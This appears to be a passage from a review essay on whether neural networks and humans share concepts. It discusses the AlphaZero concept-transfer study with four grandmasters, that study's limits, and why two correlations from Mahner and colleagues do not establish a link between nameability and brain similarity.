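AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its network for concepts that human players didn't have. They looked for directions in the network's activity that separated its preferred lines of play from worse ones. They kept those that appeared in its own games, fitted human games poorly, and represented concepts another network could learn from examples.

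They then gave four grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these concepts. The players first tried to find the best moves, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and finally attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. The study measured networks and human behaviour, but not brains.

A network can therefore represent a useful distinction that people have neither named nor used, and people can still learn at least part of it from examples. This is some evidence against the idea that shared concepts have to come from human data. The players and the network had the same rules and difficult task, which was apparently enough for the concepts to transfer.

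The players' improvement is weaker evidence that they ended up with the same representations as AlphaZero. They may have found their own ways of choosing similar moves, and with only four players, some of the improvement could have come from practice. Schut and colleagues had also discarded concepts that they couldn't teach to another network, so we don't know how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

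### From nameability to brain similarity

None of these studies measured whether a network matches the human brain better on distinctions that people name more readily. It is tempting to infer this from Mahner and colleagues' results, since universal dimensions were more recognisable and models with more of them better predicted macaque neurons. But two positive correlations don't guarantee a third. If *A* correlates with *B*, and *B* with *C*, then

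$$r_{AC} \;\ge\; r_{AB}\,r_{BC} - \sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}$$

Universality had a correlation of 0.63 with category consistency and 0.74 with success at predicting neurons. Even if both figures had come from the same set of items, the correlation between category consistency and success at predicting neurons could be as low as −0.06. The link is weaker still because the first figure compares dimensions and the second compares whole models. Category consistency is also only a rough substitute for nameability.

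*Grounded conceptual relations without linguistic experience* (Gao, Licata and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question by studying such relations in both human MEG recordings and language models. For vision, researchers could take dimensions from Mahner and colleagues' models that are equally universal but differ in how easily people can put them into words, and test which better predict human brain activity. They would also need to control for how often the relevant objects appear in the training images, because common things tend to have common names.
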